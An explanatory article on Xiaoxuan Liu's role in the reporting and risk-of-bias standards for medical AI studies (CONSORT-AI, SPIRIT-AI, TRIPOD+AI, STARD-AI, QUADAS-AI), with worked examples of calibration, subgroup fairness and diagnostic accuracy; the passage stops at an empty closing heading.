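# Xiaoxuan Liu's work on TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI and QUADAS-AI, the evidence standards for medical AI

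## Liu's route into evidence standards, and the two trial guidelines that came first

Xiaoxuan Liu is a British-trained doctor and researcher who works on how to test artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine. She helped lead the development of SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, two guidelines published in September 2020. SPIRIT-AI lists what the plan for a clinical trial of medical AI should contain, and CONSORT-AI does the same for the trial's published report. Liu then joined the groups developing three more standards. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies of prediction models, which estimate a person's probability of having a condition now or developing it later. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition. QUADAS-AI, outlined in 2021, is a tool for judging whether the design or conduct of such a study could have distorted its result.

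Liu graduated in medicine from the University of Birmingham in 2015 and worked as an ophthalmology doctor in the National Health Service (NHS). Her PhD, also at Birmingham, ran from 2017 to 2021, so both trial guidelines date from her time as a doctoral student. According to her University of Birmingham staff profile, *Dr Xiaoxuan Liu MBChB, PhD*, her thesis was on uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye, and she led the clinical validation of an automated technique for measuring that inflammation from eye scans. So she was studying whether doctors can rely on a machine's reading of an image before she worked on the guidelines.

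She later worked as a health scientist at Apple. The Birmingham profile lists three current posts: honorary associate professor in AI and digital health, Principal Scientist and Health Research Lead at Microsoft AI, and deputy editor at the journal *NEJM AI*. BMJ Future Health's profile, *Xiao Liu*, also lists her as Health Research Lead at Microsoft AI and deputy editor at *NEJM AI*. Neither profile is dated, but Liu co-wrote *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), an April 2026 paper on Microsoft's AI assistant, so the Microsoft post was probably current that spring. The two profiles are the only sources for the deputy editorship.

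### The 2019 review

In September 2019 *The Lancet Digital Health* published *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases*, a systematic review with Liu as first author. It examined whether deep learning can diagnose disease from medical images as well as health professionals can. Deep learning is a kind of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, and most modern image recognition relies on it. Liu, Faes and colleagues (2019) searched four databases for work published between January 2012 and June 2019 and found 31,587 studies, of which 82 made the comparison and met the other criteria.

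Much of the evidence in those 82 papers was unusable. Working out a test's accuracy requires four counts: the sick people it flagged, the sick people it missed, the healthy people it cleared and the healthy people it flagged by mistake. These counts are used to calculate sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the test catches) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the test clears). Thirteen of the 82 papers did not supply enough data to reconstruct the counts. Only 25 included an external evaluation, which tests the model on data from a source other than the one it was developed on. Without one, a high score may reflect the peculiarities of one hospital's scanners and patients. Only 14 of those 25 tested the model and the professionals on the same sample. When the samples differ, a difference in scores may arise because one sample was harder.

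In the 14 studies that allowed a fair comparison, pooled sensitivity was 87.0% for the models and 86.4% for the professionals, and pooled specificity was 92.5% and 90.5%. The margins of uncertainty overlap widely. These are best-case figures, because the reviewers took the most accurate result from each study. They concluded that the models and professionals performed equivalently, but gave equal prominence to how few studies could support any conclusion. They wrote that poor reporting was "prevalent" in deep learning studies and limited interpretation of the accuracy figures, and they called for new reporting standards.

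The University of Birmingham's *Patients set to benefit from new guidelines on artificial intelligence health solutions*, the announcement that accompanied the guidelines a year later, puts this much more starkly, reporting that fewer than 1% of 20,500 studies were good enough for independent readers to trust. That is misleading, because a broad search brings in thousands of papers on other questions, and most of them will have been excluded for that reason, without anyone judging their quality. Fourteen out of 82, or about 17%, is the fairer figure, though still a poor one.

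### What a reporting guideline can do

A reporting guideline is a checklist of the minimum information that a paper on a given type of study should contain. The EQUATOR Network, an international body, registers and promotes such guidelines for health research. CONSORT, which dates from 1996, is the established checklist for randomised trials, which assign participants by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. Its 2010 version had 25 items. SPIRIT, from 2013, is the equivalent for trial protocols, the plans investigators write before a trial begins. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI extend these checklists to studies of AI, keeping the existing items and adding or adapting some.

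Such a checklist governs what investigators disclose and leaves the running of the trial to them. The SPIRIT-AI paper, *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020), says explicitly that it is not meant to prescribe methods. Its companion, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020), was published the same day. Item 19 of the companion asks investigators to report any analysis they made of the AI system's errors or, if they made none, to explain why, so a trial with no error analysis can satisfy the item with a one-sentence explanation.

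Readers judge the trial itself with a different instrument, a risk-of-bias tool, which is a set of questions about whether a study's design or conduct could have distorted its result. For example, investigators might report that they discarded a third of the scans as too blurred for the AI system. That disclosure meets the requirement of a reporting guideline, but a reader using a risk-of-bias tool may still conclude that the accuracy figure is inflated. Reporting guidelines are needed because the reader could not make that judgment if the investigators didn't disclose the discarded scans.

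Liu gives her own reason for the guidelines in *Improving the quality of evidence of clinical trials for AI interventions*, a web page from Health Data Research UK, one of the project's funders. She writes that they will help to place authors, reviewers and editors "on a level playing field", so that AI trials have the highest level of evidence behind them. A shared checklist does the first, since everyone involved in publishing a trial works from the same list. The second is more of a hope, because a checklist improves the account of a trial, but improves the trial itself only if investigators read it early enough to plan for it. Liu and colleagues say they expect the guidelines to encourage such early planning.

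### How the group made the two guidelines

The team had few published trials to build on. In May 2019 they searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, and found 316 trials of AI, of which 62 were complete and seven had published results. Only two of the seven referred to CONSORT. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their discussions could not always draw on real examples, but say they wanted to address poor reporting as early as possible, before many more trials appeared.

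An operations team of Liu, Samantha Cruz Rivera, Melanie Calvert and Alastair Denniston drew candidate items from AI-specific points in these trials and from the findings of the 2019 review. After consulting a 15-member steering group, which included Liu, and 19 other experts, the team had 29 candidates.

These went into a Delphi survey, in which experts rate proposed items in repeated rounds and see the group's ratings before they rate again. The organisers invited 169 people in September 2019, and 103 took part. They scored each item from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant "important and critical". Ninety-one returned for the second round, and participants proposed 12 further items. In January 2020, 31 people from the survey met in Birmingham for two days to consider all 41 items. For each item, they reviewed the scores and comments, discussed it, changed the wording if they wished and voted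 by anonymous keypad. An item needed 80% of the vote to pass.

The CONSORT-AI item on poor-quality input data, one of the most useful, got 77% in the first vote, which was one vote short of passing with about thirty people voting. The group reworded it, agreed unanimously to vote again and passed it with 97%, so voters had evidently objected more to the phrasing than to the idea. Another 34 people then tried out the draft checklists, after which the Operations Team changed only wording.

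A procedure like this yields agreement among people whom the organisers largely chose. The steering group supplied the first names, those people could suggest others, and some joined after reading the project's announcement. Participants included clinicians, statisticians, computer scientists, company representatives, journal editors, regulators and patients. One of the patients, Elaine Manna, has age-related macular degeneration and had taken part in an AI study at Moorfields Eye Hospital. The survey and the vote measured how important the participants thought each item was, but did not test whether the items help anyone tell a sound trial from a weak one.

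### What the author list can show about Liu's part

CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI have the same 40 authors. Liu is first and Cruz Rivera second on CONSORT-AI, and they swap places on SPIRIT-AI. By convention, the first author of a medical paper did the largest share of the work, but the order does not show whose ideas prevailed. The contributions statement in the *Nature Medicine* version of the CONSORT-AI paper (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) does not settle this either, because it credits the concept, design and interpretation to "all authors". It lists Liu among the five people who drafted the text, but not among the four who obtained the funding.

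The Operations Team framed the candidate items, wrote explanatory text for them, drafted the checklists after the meeting and made the final wording changes. That work carries real influence over what others vote on. But Liu is not listed among the 31 members of the Consensus Group, who settled the content of the items, which suggests that she helped to write the items but did not vote on them. The organisers anonymised the survey data and the meeting voted in secret, so neither paper links a particular item to a particular person. BMJ Future Health's term, "co-led", fits this evidence well. The University of Birmingham lists the two trial guidelines among projects that Liu led, and describes her part in TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI as "contributing".

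### What the new items ask for

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the 2010 checklist. Six describe the AI system in use. The other eight cover the title and abstract (two items), the system's purpose and intended users, the eligibility of patients and of their data (two items), how the system is integrated into each hospital, its errors, and access to the system or its code. SPIRIT-AI has a counterpart to each of the 14, plus an item on the existing evidence for the system. A reader who has both a trial's protocol and its report can compare what investigators planned with what they did.

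Item 5(i) covers the version of the algorithm. Developers update software often, so if a report omits the version, a reader cannot judge whether the result applies to the product now on sale, or whether the earlier studies that justified the trial tested the same system. Authors should also state whether the version changed during the trial, because if it did, the result combines the performance of two systems.

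Two items deal with bad data. Liu and colleagues give the example of a patient who is eligible for a CT scan and has one, but whose scan is too poor for the AI system to use. Item 4a(ii) requires authors to report this as a separate exclusion, because the data failed the entry criteria even though the patient met them. Under item 5(iii), which was nearly dropped, they report how much data was missing or substandard and what happened to the patients concerned. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether the system works for all patients or only for those with clean scans. Authors should report the same for the comparison group where relevant, because radiologists also have trouble reading blurred scans.

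The guideline has one item on how people handle the data going into the system and another on how they act on its output. Item 5(iv), on the input side, covers the user's role and expertise. An endoscopist, for example, may pick the video clips in which an algorithm then looks for polyps, the small growths in the bowel that can turn cancerous, so part of the performance is due to the endoscopist. Without details of the user's role and expertise, a reader cannot judge whether less practised staff would get the same result, or whether a given mistake was the user's or the system's. Item 5(vi) covers the output side, and the paper's example is a system that gives a percentage likelihood of skin cancer. The report should state what clinicians did with that number, for instance that they removed the lesion if the likelihood was above 80%. The trial therefore tests the software together with that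 rule. If the threshold were 50%, more people would have surgery with the same software.

Item 19, on errors, is listed under harms. Safety came up repeatedly in the survey comments and at the meeting. Participants worried that a change in an image invisible to the eye can change a diagnosis, and that a system used in many places at once would repeat its mistake in all of them. An overall accuracy figure can hide misses concentrated in one kind of patient, and without an error analysis a reader cannot judge for whom the system is safe. The item does not fully address these concerns, because it allows an opt-out and does not require a comparison of error rates between groups of patients. Liu and colleagues only recommend that comparison in their discussion.

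The group debated whether to cover systems that keep learning from new data after deployment, but excluded them because they knew of no real examples in health care at the time. They also acknowledged that most medical AI then did detection, diagnosis and triage, and that this had probably shaped their choice of items. For papers that develop a predictive model or evaluate a diagnostic one without running a trial, they referred researchers to TRIPOD-ML, which became TRIPOD+AI, and STARD-AI. Both guidelines were still unfinished in 2020.

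## TRIPOD+AI: reporting models that predict disease

TRIPOD+AI, which *The BMJ* published in April 2024, is the reporting guideline for studies that develop or test a clinical prediction model. Such a model combines several facts about a person, called predictors, into a single estimate of risk. The Framingham score estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease, and FRAX estimates the risk of fractures due to osteoporosis. Doctors use these estimates to make decisions such as whether to refer a patient for more tests or start treatment. TRIPOD+AI covers studies that build a model or check its predictions, CONSORT-AI covers trials of a model's effect on patients, and STARD-AI covers studies of a single AI test that reads an image.

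### Why the 2015 checklist no longer sufficed

TRIPOD+AI replaces TRIPOD 2015 (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis). The 2015 checklist had 22 items and mainly suited regression, the most common method at the time. A regression model multiplies each predictor, such as age or blood pressure, by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Authors can publish the weights so that any reader can calculate a new patient's risk.

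Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in *TRIPOD+AI statement* that machine learning models usually do not reduce to a simple equation, and that sometimes even their predictors are unclear. Readers therefore need something else, such as the model's code, to test a model themselves. Medical statisticians and machine learning researchers also use the term "validation data" differently. Medical statisticians usually mean data kept aside to test a finished model. Machine learning researchers can also mean data used to adjust the model's settings, and scores on such data overstate the model's performance. TRIPOD+AI therefore uses the term "evaluation" throughout.

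Meanwhile, models had become much easier to produce. Researchers published at least 731 studies of prediction models for covid-19 in the first year of the pandemic. Statisticians had also worked out better ways to calculate how many patients such a study needs, and fairness and open science were getting more attention.

The group first planned a separate guideline for machine learning. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) described it as an extension of the 2015 checklist. By 2024 the name had changed from TRIPOD-AI to TRIPOD+AI, to show that one checklist now covers both regression and machine learning. A single checklist makes sense because most of the 2015 items applied to both, and many machine learning methods grew out of statistics, which makes the two hard to separate. There are also often several models for predicting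 the same outcome, and a hospital choosing between a regression and a neural network needs the same facts about each.

TRIPOD+AI replaces the 2015 checklist, whereas CONSORT-AI is an add-on. Researchers should use TRIPOD+AI for ordinary regression studies too, and Collins and colleagues say that nobody should use the 2015 checklist any longer. In January 2025, however, the EQUATOR Network was still telling authors on its *TRIPOD + AI statement* page to consult the paper explaining the old checklist until a new explanatory paper appeared.

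### Liu's role and the making of the checklist

Gary Collins of the University of Oxford and Karel Moons of University Medical Centre Utrecht, who both co-wrote the 2015 version, convened an eight-person steering group that included themselves and Liu. The group settled the list of candidate items, picked people for the survey and decided what to do with a borderline item. According to the paper's contributions statement, Liu was one of ten people who designed the surveys, but she did not attend the final consensus meeting. She was not an author of the 2021 protocol. Collins and Moons drafted the first list of items, and Collins drafted the paper. The University of Birmingham describes Liu as "contributing" to the work, which seems accurate.

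The steering group drew up 65 candidate items, 37 of them about methods, from TRIPOD 2015, reviews of published machine learning studies and other checklists, including SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI. Collins and colleagues do not say where each item came from, but two in the final version closely resemble CONSORT-AI items. Item 27a covers how to handle poor or missing input data when the model is in use, and item 27b covers the expertise its users need.

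The organisers then ran a Delphi survey in two rounds. In spring 2021 they invited 292 people to the first round, and 170 responded. The following winter they invited 395 to the second, and 200 responded. These totals include a few partial responses. Participants graded each item as one that authors could omit, might include, should ideally include or must include. An item reached agreement if at least 70% chose one of the top two grades. The team dropped, merged or reworded the items that fell short in the first round, which left 59 for the second.

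The organisers added a meeting with nine members of a patient and public group in April 2022, then revised the draft for clarity. Collins and colleagues call this their only departure from the protocol, but there was at least one more. They used the four grades of agreement instead of the five-point scale they had planned. This is unlikely to have made much difference.

Twenty-eight people joined the online consensus meeting in July 2022, one of them without a vote. They discussed and voted on only 17 items: 16 that were new or reworded, and one that had missed the threshold. The other items were accepted based on the survey. All 28 people were among the paper's 34 authors, so nobody from outside the author group took part in the meeting.

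Collins and colleagues describe the process as an "international multi-stakeholder" consensus. The 200 second-round participants came from 27 countries on six continents, but very unevenly. Europe supplied 123, North America 56, Asia ten, Australasia seven, South America three and Africa one. The UK, the US, the Netherlands and Canada accounted for 145 of the 200. The survey was in English only. Statisticians and machine learning researchers were the largest groups, while three participants listed patient representation as a field and one listed ethics.

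This matters less for items such as sample size, which needs justifying for the same reasons in Lagos as in Oxford. But the panel also decided what authors should disclose about health inequalities, care settings and missing inputs, and staff at hospitals with patchy records or few specialists might have had different priorities. One author, André Pascal Kengne, works in Cape Town. "International" accurately describes where the participants lived, but it is weak evidence that researchers in poorer countries endorsed the result.

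### What the items let a reader check

The checklist has 27 main items, divided into 52 subitems. Some apply only to developing a model and others only to evaluating one, so a team testing somebody else's model can skip the development items.

Several items establish what the model is for. Item 3b requires authors to state which patients the model is meant for, where it fits into their care and who will use it. Item 8a covers the predicted outcome and the time horizon, since a 10% risk of stroke within a year calls for a different response from a 10% risk within a decade. If the model sorts people into categories such as "high risk", item 15 requires authors to give the reason for the cut-off.

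A reader also needs to know whether the patients in the study resemble those in the clinic. Item 5a covers the sources of the development and evaluation data, reported separately, and how representative the data are. Item 16 covers any differences between the development and evaluation data. For a model built on hospital records, general practice is a harder test than more patients from the same hospital, so the same score there is stronger evidence that the model works in new settings.

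Under item 10, authors should justify the number of patients. A flexible model trained on few cases can learn chance patterns in the data, which is called overfitting, and its predictions then fail in new patients. Item 11 covers missing data. If doctors order a blood test mainly for patients who look ill, a study that excludes everyone without a result will contain too many sick people, and readers can detect this only if the authors report whom they excluded.

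Item 13 covers rebalanced training data. When an outcome is rare, developers sometimes adjust the data so that cases and non-cases are about equally common. A model trained on data in which about half the people have the disease overstates the risk for real patients unless someone corrects it. Authors who rebalance should explain why and how they did so, and describe any correction they made.

The two main aspects of a model's performance are discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model separates people who have or develop the condition from those who do not. It is usually measured by the c statistic, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the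 outcome occurs. A model that doubles everyone's predicted risk still ranks people correctly, so it can have excellent discrimination but poor calibration. A doctor who used that model to treat patients above a fixed risk would treat too many. Item 12e covers the choice of performance measures, and item 23a covers the results, with confidence intervals.

Under item 22, authors should provide the full model as a formula, code or an online interface, in enough detail for others to make predictions for new patients. They must also disclose any restrictions on access, so a company can keep its model proprietary if it discloses this.

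Item 18 covers open science: funding, conflicts of interest, the protocol, registration, data and analysis code. Authors with no protocol or registration can comply by saying so. Similarly, they can comply with item 19, on patient and public involvement, by saying that there was none. Item 19 was the item that missed the threshold, with 69% support, but the steering group kept it for discussion and it was included in the final checklist.

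### Fairness, and why an average can mislead

A decision at almost any stage of the work can make a prediction model unfair to some groups of people. Collins and colleagues therefore covered fairness in twelve of the checklist's items and subitems. Only item 14 is specifically about fairness, and under it authors describe any methods they used to address the problem. That item would achieve little alone, because authors who did nothing have nothing to describe.

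The others follow the order of a study. Authors describe known health inequalities (3c), how representative the data are (5a), and whether they prepared the data (7) and assessed the outcome (8a) in the same way across groups. If doctors test one group for a disease less often, the records will contain fewer diagnoses for that group, and a model trained on them will underestimate its members' risk. When the outcome or a predictor depends on judgment, authors describe the people who made that judgment (8b and 9c). They report any updating of the model for particular groups (12f), differences between groups in the data (20b) and performance in key subgroups (23a). The discussion should cover fairness (25) and limitations such as an unrepresentative sample (26).

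Item 23a is probably the most important of these. For example, groups A and B each contain 1,000 people with a true risk of 15%, but the model predicts 10% for everyone in group A and 20% for everyone in group B.

| | People | Cases predicted | Cases that occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 100 | 150 |
| Group B | 1,000 | 200 | 150 |
| Both groups | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |

The model predicts 300 cases overall and 300 occur, so its average calibration looks perfect, but it predicts a third too few cases in group A and a third too many in group B. If doctors offer preventive treatment to anyone with a risk above 12%, everyone in both groups should get it. But doctors who follow the model will treat all of group B and nobody in group A, where 150 people will fall ill.

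A calibration plot, which compares predicted with observed risk at each level of prediction, would reveal this particular error without separating the groups. It would show that people with a prediction of 10% really have a risk of 15%. But in real data the groups' predictions overlap, and errors can also cancel out at every point on the plot. For instance, if half the people given a 15% risk belong to a group whose true risk is 10%, and half to a group whose true risk is 20%, the plot would look flawless at that point, and only separate results for each group would reveal the problem.

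Under item 23a, authors decide which subgroups are "key", so they can still miss an important one. Collins and colleagues also warn that including every group in the data does not guarantee a fair model.

### Judging quality with PROBAST

Like CONSORT-AI, TRIPOD+AI sets out what authors should report, not how well they should do the work. Collins and colleagues acknowledge this limit and refer readers who want to judge a study's quality to PROBAST, the Prediction model Risk Of Bias ASsessment Tool.

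PROBAST, published in 2019, had 20 questions about a study's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updated it for machine learning and has 34 questions, 16 on developing a model and 18 on evaluating one. Many of them are for judging what authors report under a TRIPOD+AI item. Under item 11, for example, authors report how they handled missing data, and a reader using PROBAST+AI judges whether they handled it appropriately. Other questions cover whether the sample was large enough and whether information from the training data leaked into the test.

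The main change is the split between developing a model and evaluating it. Moons and colleagues compare a model to a drug, which a company develops once but researchers can test many times. They use the term "quality" for development and reserve "risk of bias" for evaluation, where a study's estimate can differ from the model's true performance. Researchers can evaluate a badly built model rigorously, and readers can then trust the finding that it performs poorly.

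The reader answers each question on a scale from yes to no, or records that there is no information, and then rates each area as low, high or unclear concern. The tool does not produce a score, and a single "no" does not determine the rating. The reader separately judges whether the model suits the intended patients and purpose. If a study leaves out the relevant facts, the reader can only rate it "unclear".

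PROBAST+AI has 28 authors, including Xiaoxuan Liu (and Nan Liu, a different researcher). She was not in the ten-person working group that designed the tool. The paper credits her, like all the authors, with revising and approving the text. The paper states in one place that PROBAST+AI "may replace" the original PROBAST and in others that it does. Since the new version also covers regression, there seems little reason to keep using the old one.

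### How fully papers follow TRIPOD+AI

Singh (2025), in *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality of Artificial Intelligence Prediction*, compared 522 abstracts about AI models in orthopaedics, 214 from the 18 months before the guideline's publication and 308 from the 18 months after. He checked them against four items from the guideline's separate list for abstracts. The share giving both the number of patients and the number of outcomes rose from 32.7% to 39.9%, a difference that chance could explain. The share giving confidence intervals or a similar measure of precision fell from 18.7% to 16.6%. One abstract from before the guideline and three from after it gave a study registration. No abstract met all four items.

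This result is discouraging but early. The second period began on the day the guideline was published, so it includes many papers that were finished before the guideline was available. Singh was also the only scorer, and an abstract may omit information that the full paper contains.

Other reviews scored full papers, but some of those papers are too old to show any effect of TRIPOD+AI. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, reviewed 53 studies published between 2020 and 2023. The 22 machine learning studies met 28.4% of the applicable TRIPOD+AI items on average, and the 31 regression studies met 38.1% of those in TRIPOD 2015. The title overstates this gap because the two groups were scored on different checklists and the newer one is more demanding, as the paper acknowledges. The absolute figures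 are more informative. None of the 53 studies fully reported how it chose its sample size, and only one of the 22 machine learning studies described its model fully enough to satisfy item 22.

Studies often fail to assess or report calibration. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* reviewed 75 studies and could extract a measure of discrimination from 64, but only 38 reported calibration. In *Reporting of external validation studies needs improvement* (2026), Whittle, Legha and colleagues found that 57 of 89 external evaluations of cancer models from mid-2023 had assessed calibration. None of the 89 examined whether performance differed between centres or subgroups, so they would have missed an error like the one in the example above.

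Fairness is also poorly reported. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data from breast cancer pathology reports* reviewed nine studies and found that only one fully reported its approach to fairness and eight did not mention patient involvement. These studies evaluated language models, though, and TRIPOD+AI was not primarily designed for those. Partheniadis and colleagues marked item 14, which covers fairness, as not applicable to any of the 22 machine learning studies they assessed, so those studies were not marked down if they did not report on fairness.

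The overall percentages in such reviews are hard to compare. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction Across the Cancer Care Continuum* reported average adherence of 60% across 28 studies, about twice the covid-19 figure. But it passed all 28 on both title and abstract, while Partheniadis and colleagues, who counted an item only if a paper met every element of it, passed three of 22 on the title and none on the abstract. Such a wide gap on such basic items is probably due in large part to scoring. In December 2025 de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues published a standard scoring tool to address this problem in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*. It divides the guideline into 136 elements with set scoring rules, and Collins and Moons are among its authors.

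## STARD-AI and QUADAS-AI: reporting and judging diagnostic accuracy

STARD-AI, which *Nature Medicine* published in September 2025, is the reporting guideline for studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition. QUADAS-AI is meant to be the risk-of-bias tool for the same studies, but its developers had not published a final version by early 2026. The results of these studies are usually simpler than those for the prediction models that TRIPOD+AI covers, because the system gives each person a yes or no answer that is either right or wrong.

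### A diagnostic accuracy study in numbers

In a diagnostic accuracy study, researchers give the same people two tests. The index test is the one they are evaluating, here an AI system. The reference standard is the best available way of determining whether a person has the condition, such as a biopsy for cancer. The researchers then count how often the two results agree.

Suppose 1,000 people have a scan and the reference standard shows that 100 of them are ill. The AI system flags 90 of the ill people and 90 of the healthy ones.

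| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The system catches 90 of the 100 ill people and clears 810 of the 900 healthy ones, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. But only half of its 180 alarms are right, because there are nine times as many healthy people as ill ones.

That share depends on how common the condition is. If only 2% of the 1,000 people were ill, the same system would flag 18 of the 20 ill people and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so about 16% of its alarms would be right. A hospital that wants to use the system for screening therefore needs to know whether the study's patients came from the general population or from a specialist clinic, where illness is more common. Sensitivity can also differ between the two, since advanced disease is usually easier to spot than early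 disease.

Exclusions matter just as much. Suppose the study began with 120 ill people, and the researchers dropped 20 of them because the AI system could not read their images. Those 20 people still need a diagnosis. If they count as missed, the system caught 90 of 120, and its sensitivity is 75%. This is the harshest way to count them, because staff might repeat the scan or ask a doctor to read it. Readers can make this kind of calculation only if the paper reports how many people the researchers excluded and why.

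Many papers don't report whether they excluded poor-quality cases. Ju, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 studies of AI systems that look for or classify fatty deposits in the neck arteries, in *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection*. According to their table of study characteristics, 22 studies excluded poor-quality cases, one did not, and 17 did not report whether they had.

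### How the group made STARD-AI

STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) is the established checklist for these studies, and its 2015 version has 30 items. In the protocol for STARD-AI, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues (2021) explain that STARD does not cover how researchers prepare the data or develop the model, or the conflicting meanings of "validation" that also troubled the TRIPOD+AI group. AI papers also use measures that doctors may not know, such as the F-score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are right. In the example above it is 0.64. If the study had included another 10,000 healthy people and the system had correctly cleared them all, specificity would have risen to 99%, but the F-score would not have changed, because its formula does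 not count correct all-clears.

The project became public in June 2020 with a letter by Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues (2020), *Developing specific reporting guidelines for diagnostic accuracy studies assessing AI interventions*. The organisers had already searched the literature in January and surveyed 80 experts in February, who gave more than 2,500 responses. They had also held an online focus group with patients and members of the public.

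Participants in a Delphi survey rated each candidate item from "very important" to "not at all important". Items that at least 75% rated as important or very important went forward to a final meeting. Items that at least 75% put in the bottom two grades were dropped, and the rest went into a second round. Under the protocol, only the project team and steering committee would attend the final meeting, so the organisers decided which of the remaining items to include.

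Sounderajah and colleagues expected to publish STARD-AI in the third quarter of 2021, but it appeared four years late, on 15 September 2025. In the meantime, researchers testing a diagnostic AI system had to use STARD 2015 or narrower checklists such as CLAIM, which is for medical imaging. Because the literature search and expert survey for STARD-AI date from early 2020, before general-purpose language models were in wide use, its items may be better suited to systems that classify images than to chatbots that suggest a diagnosis.

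Liu was in the steering group from the start, as an author of the 2020 letter. She was not in the nine-member project team, which proposed the candidate items, ran the survey and was to draft the checklist. She is listed last among the protocol's 31 authors, usually the senior researcher's position, but most of that list is alphabetical by first name. She is third on the final paper, after Viknesh Sounderajah and Ahmad Guni.

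### What STARD-AI adds, and where TRIPOD+AI takes over

More than 240 people took part in the consensus process, and the steering committee then finalized the checklist. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 new or modified items in addition to those of STARD 2015. STARD-AI is an add-on, like CONSORT-AI, so researchers studying an ordinary blood test can keep using the 2015 checklist.

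Under the additions, authors should describe their datasets and how they handled them, the AI system and how they evaluated it, and address algorithmic bias and fairness. Sounderajah and colleagues say this information can help readers judge a study's biases and whether its findings apply elsewhere.

The boundary between STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI is not entirely clear-cut. Under the 2021 protocol, STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, whether the AI system uses scans, digitised tissue slides, health records or a combination. It can also cover systems that outline a tumour or an organ on an image. For studies that mainly develop, test or update a model that combines several predictors to estimate a person's probability of developing a condition, the protocol suggests TRIPOD-AI, as TRIPOD+AI was then called.

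But many diagnostic systems calculate a probability first and then turn it into a yes or no. For example, a system might estimate the chance of lung cancer from a chest scan and the patient's age and smoking history, then flag everyone above 20%. A paper claiming that this cut-off catches 90% of cancers is about diagnostic accuracy, so STARD-AI fits it. If it instead claims that 30% of patients with an estimate of 30% have cancer, it is about calibration and needs TRIPOD+AI. The choice depends on the claim more than on the software, and a paper that makes both claims arguably needs both checklists. They overlap further because Sounderajah and colleagues noticed that many papers both develop and test a system, and planned for STARD-AI to cover both. The two groups could coordinate, since Gary Collins and Karel Moons, who led TRIPOD+AI, were also on the STARD-AI project team.

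### Why reviewers wanted a QUADAS for AI

QUADAS (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies) is the usual risk-of-bias tool for diagnostic accuracy studies. It dates from 2003 and is used mainly in systematic reviews, where reviewers must decide how far to trust each study. The 2011 version, QUADAS-2, has four domains: patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. Reviewers rate the risk of bias in each as low, high or unclear. For the first three, they also rate applicability, meaning how well the study matches the review's question.

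In 2021 a letter to *Nature Medicine*, *A quality assessment tool for artificial intelligence-centered diagnostic test accuracy studies*, proposed a version for AI and sorted the likely biases into the same four domains. Liu, a co-author, helped draft the letter. In *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews*, Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues (2022) give examples of how bias can arise in each domain.

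In the patient selection domain, researchers testing a system that detects bowel polyps might exclude everyone with an inflamed bowel. The test then omits the cases the system is most likely to get wrong, though they will occur in any real clinic. In the index test domain, the same data may appear in both training and testing, so cases the system was trained on inflate its measured accuracy.

The reference standard can also introduce bias. In one review of AI for tuberculosis, 32 of 33 studies had a high risk of bias because the reference standard was a person's reading of the chest X-ray, without a laboratory culture to confirm it. If the person missed a case that the AI system found, the study would record a false alarm. Under flow and timing, a common problem is that doctors biopsy only suspicious-looking skin lesions and monitor the rest. A cancer that the AI system missed may then go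 unnoticed and be counted as a correct all-clear.

According to the letter, 94% of reviews of AI diagnostic studies used no AI-specific tool. That figure fits the results of Jayakumar and colleagues, who searched two databases for systematic reviews of AI diagnostic accuracy published from 2000 to 2020. Their abstract mentions 50 reviews, but the results and percentages are based on 48, which together covered 1,110 studies. Two of the 48 used a quality score for studies that extract measurements from medical images, and one borrowed questions from CLAIM. The other 45, or 94%, used general tools or none. Twelve did no quality assessment, and 27 used QUADAS-2.

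The 27 reviews that used QUADAS-2 rated 423 studies. The share with a high or unclear risk of bias was 57% for patient selection, 37% for flow and timing, 29% for the reference standard and 26% for the index test. These figures reflect poor reporting as well as poor research because they include "unclear" ratings.

The low figure for the index test is probably too reassuring. QUADAS-2 has two standard questions in that domain: whether the people interpreting the test already knew the reference result, and whether the researchers fixed the cut-off in advance. The first makes sense for a radiologist but is easy for software to pass. Neither would reveal overlap between the training and test data. Reviewers may add their own questions, and eight of the 48 reviews adapted an existing tool, each in a different way.

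### An unfinished tool, and a new QUADAS

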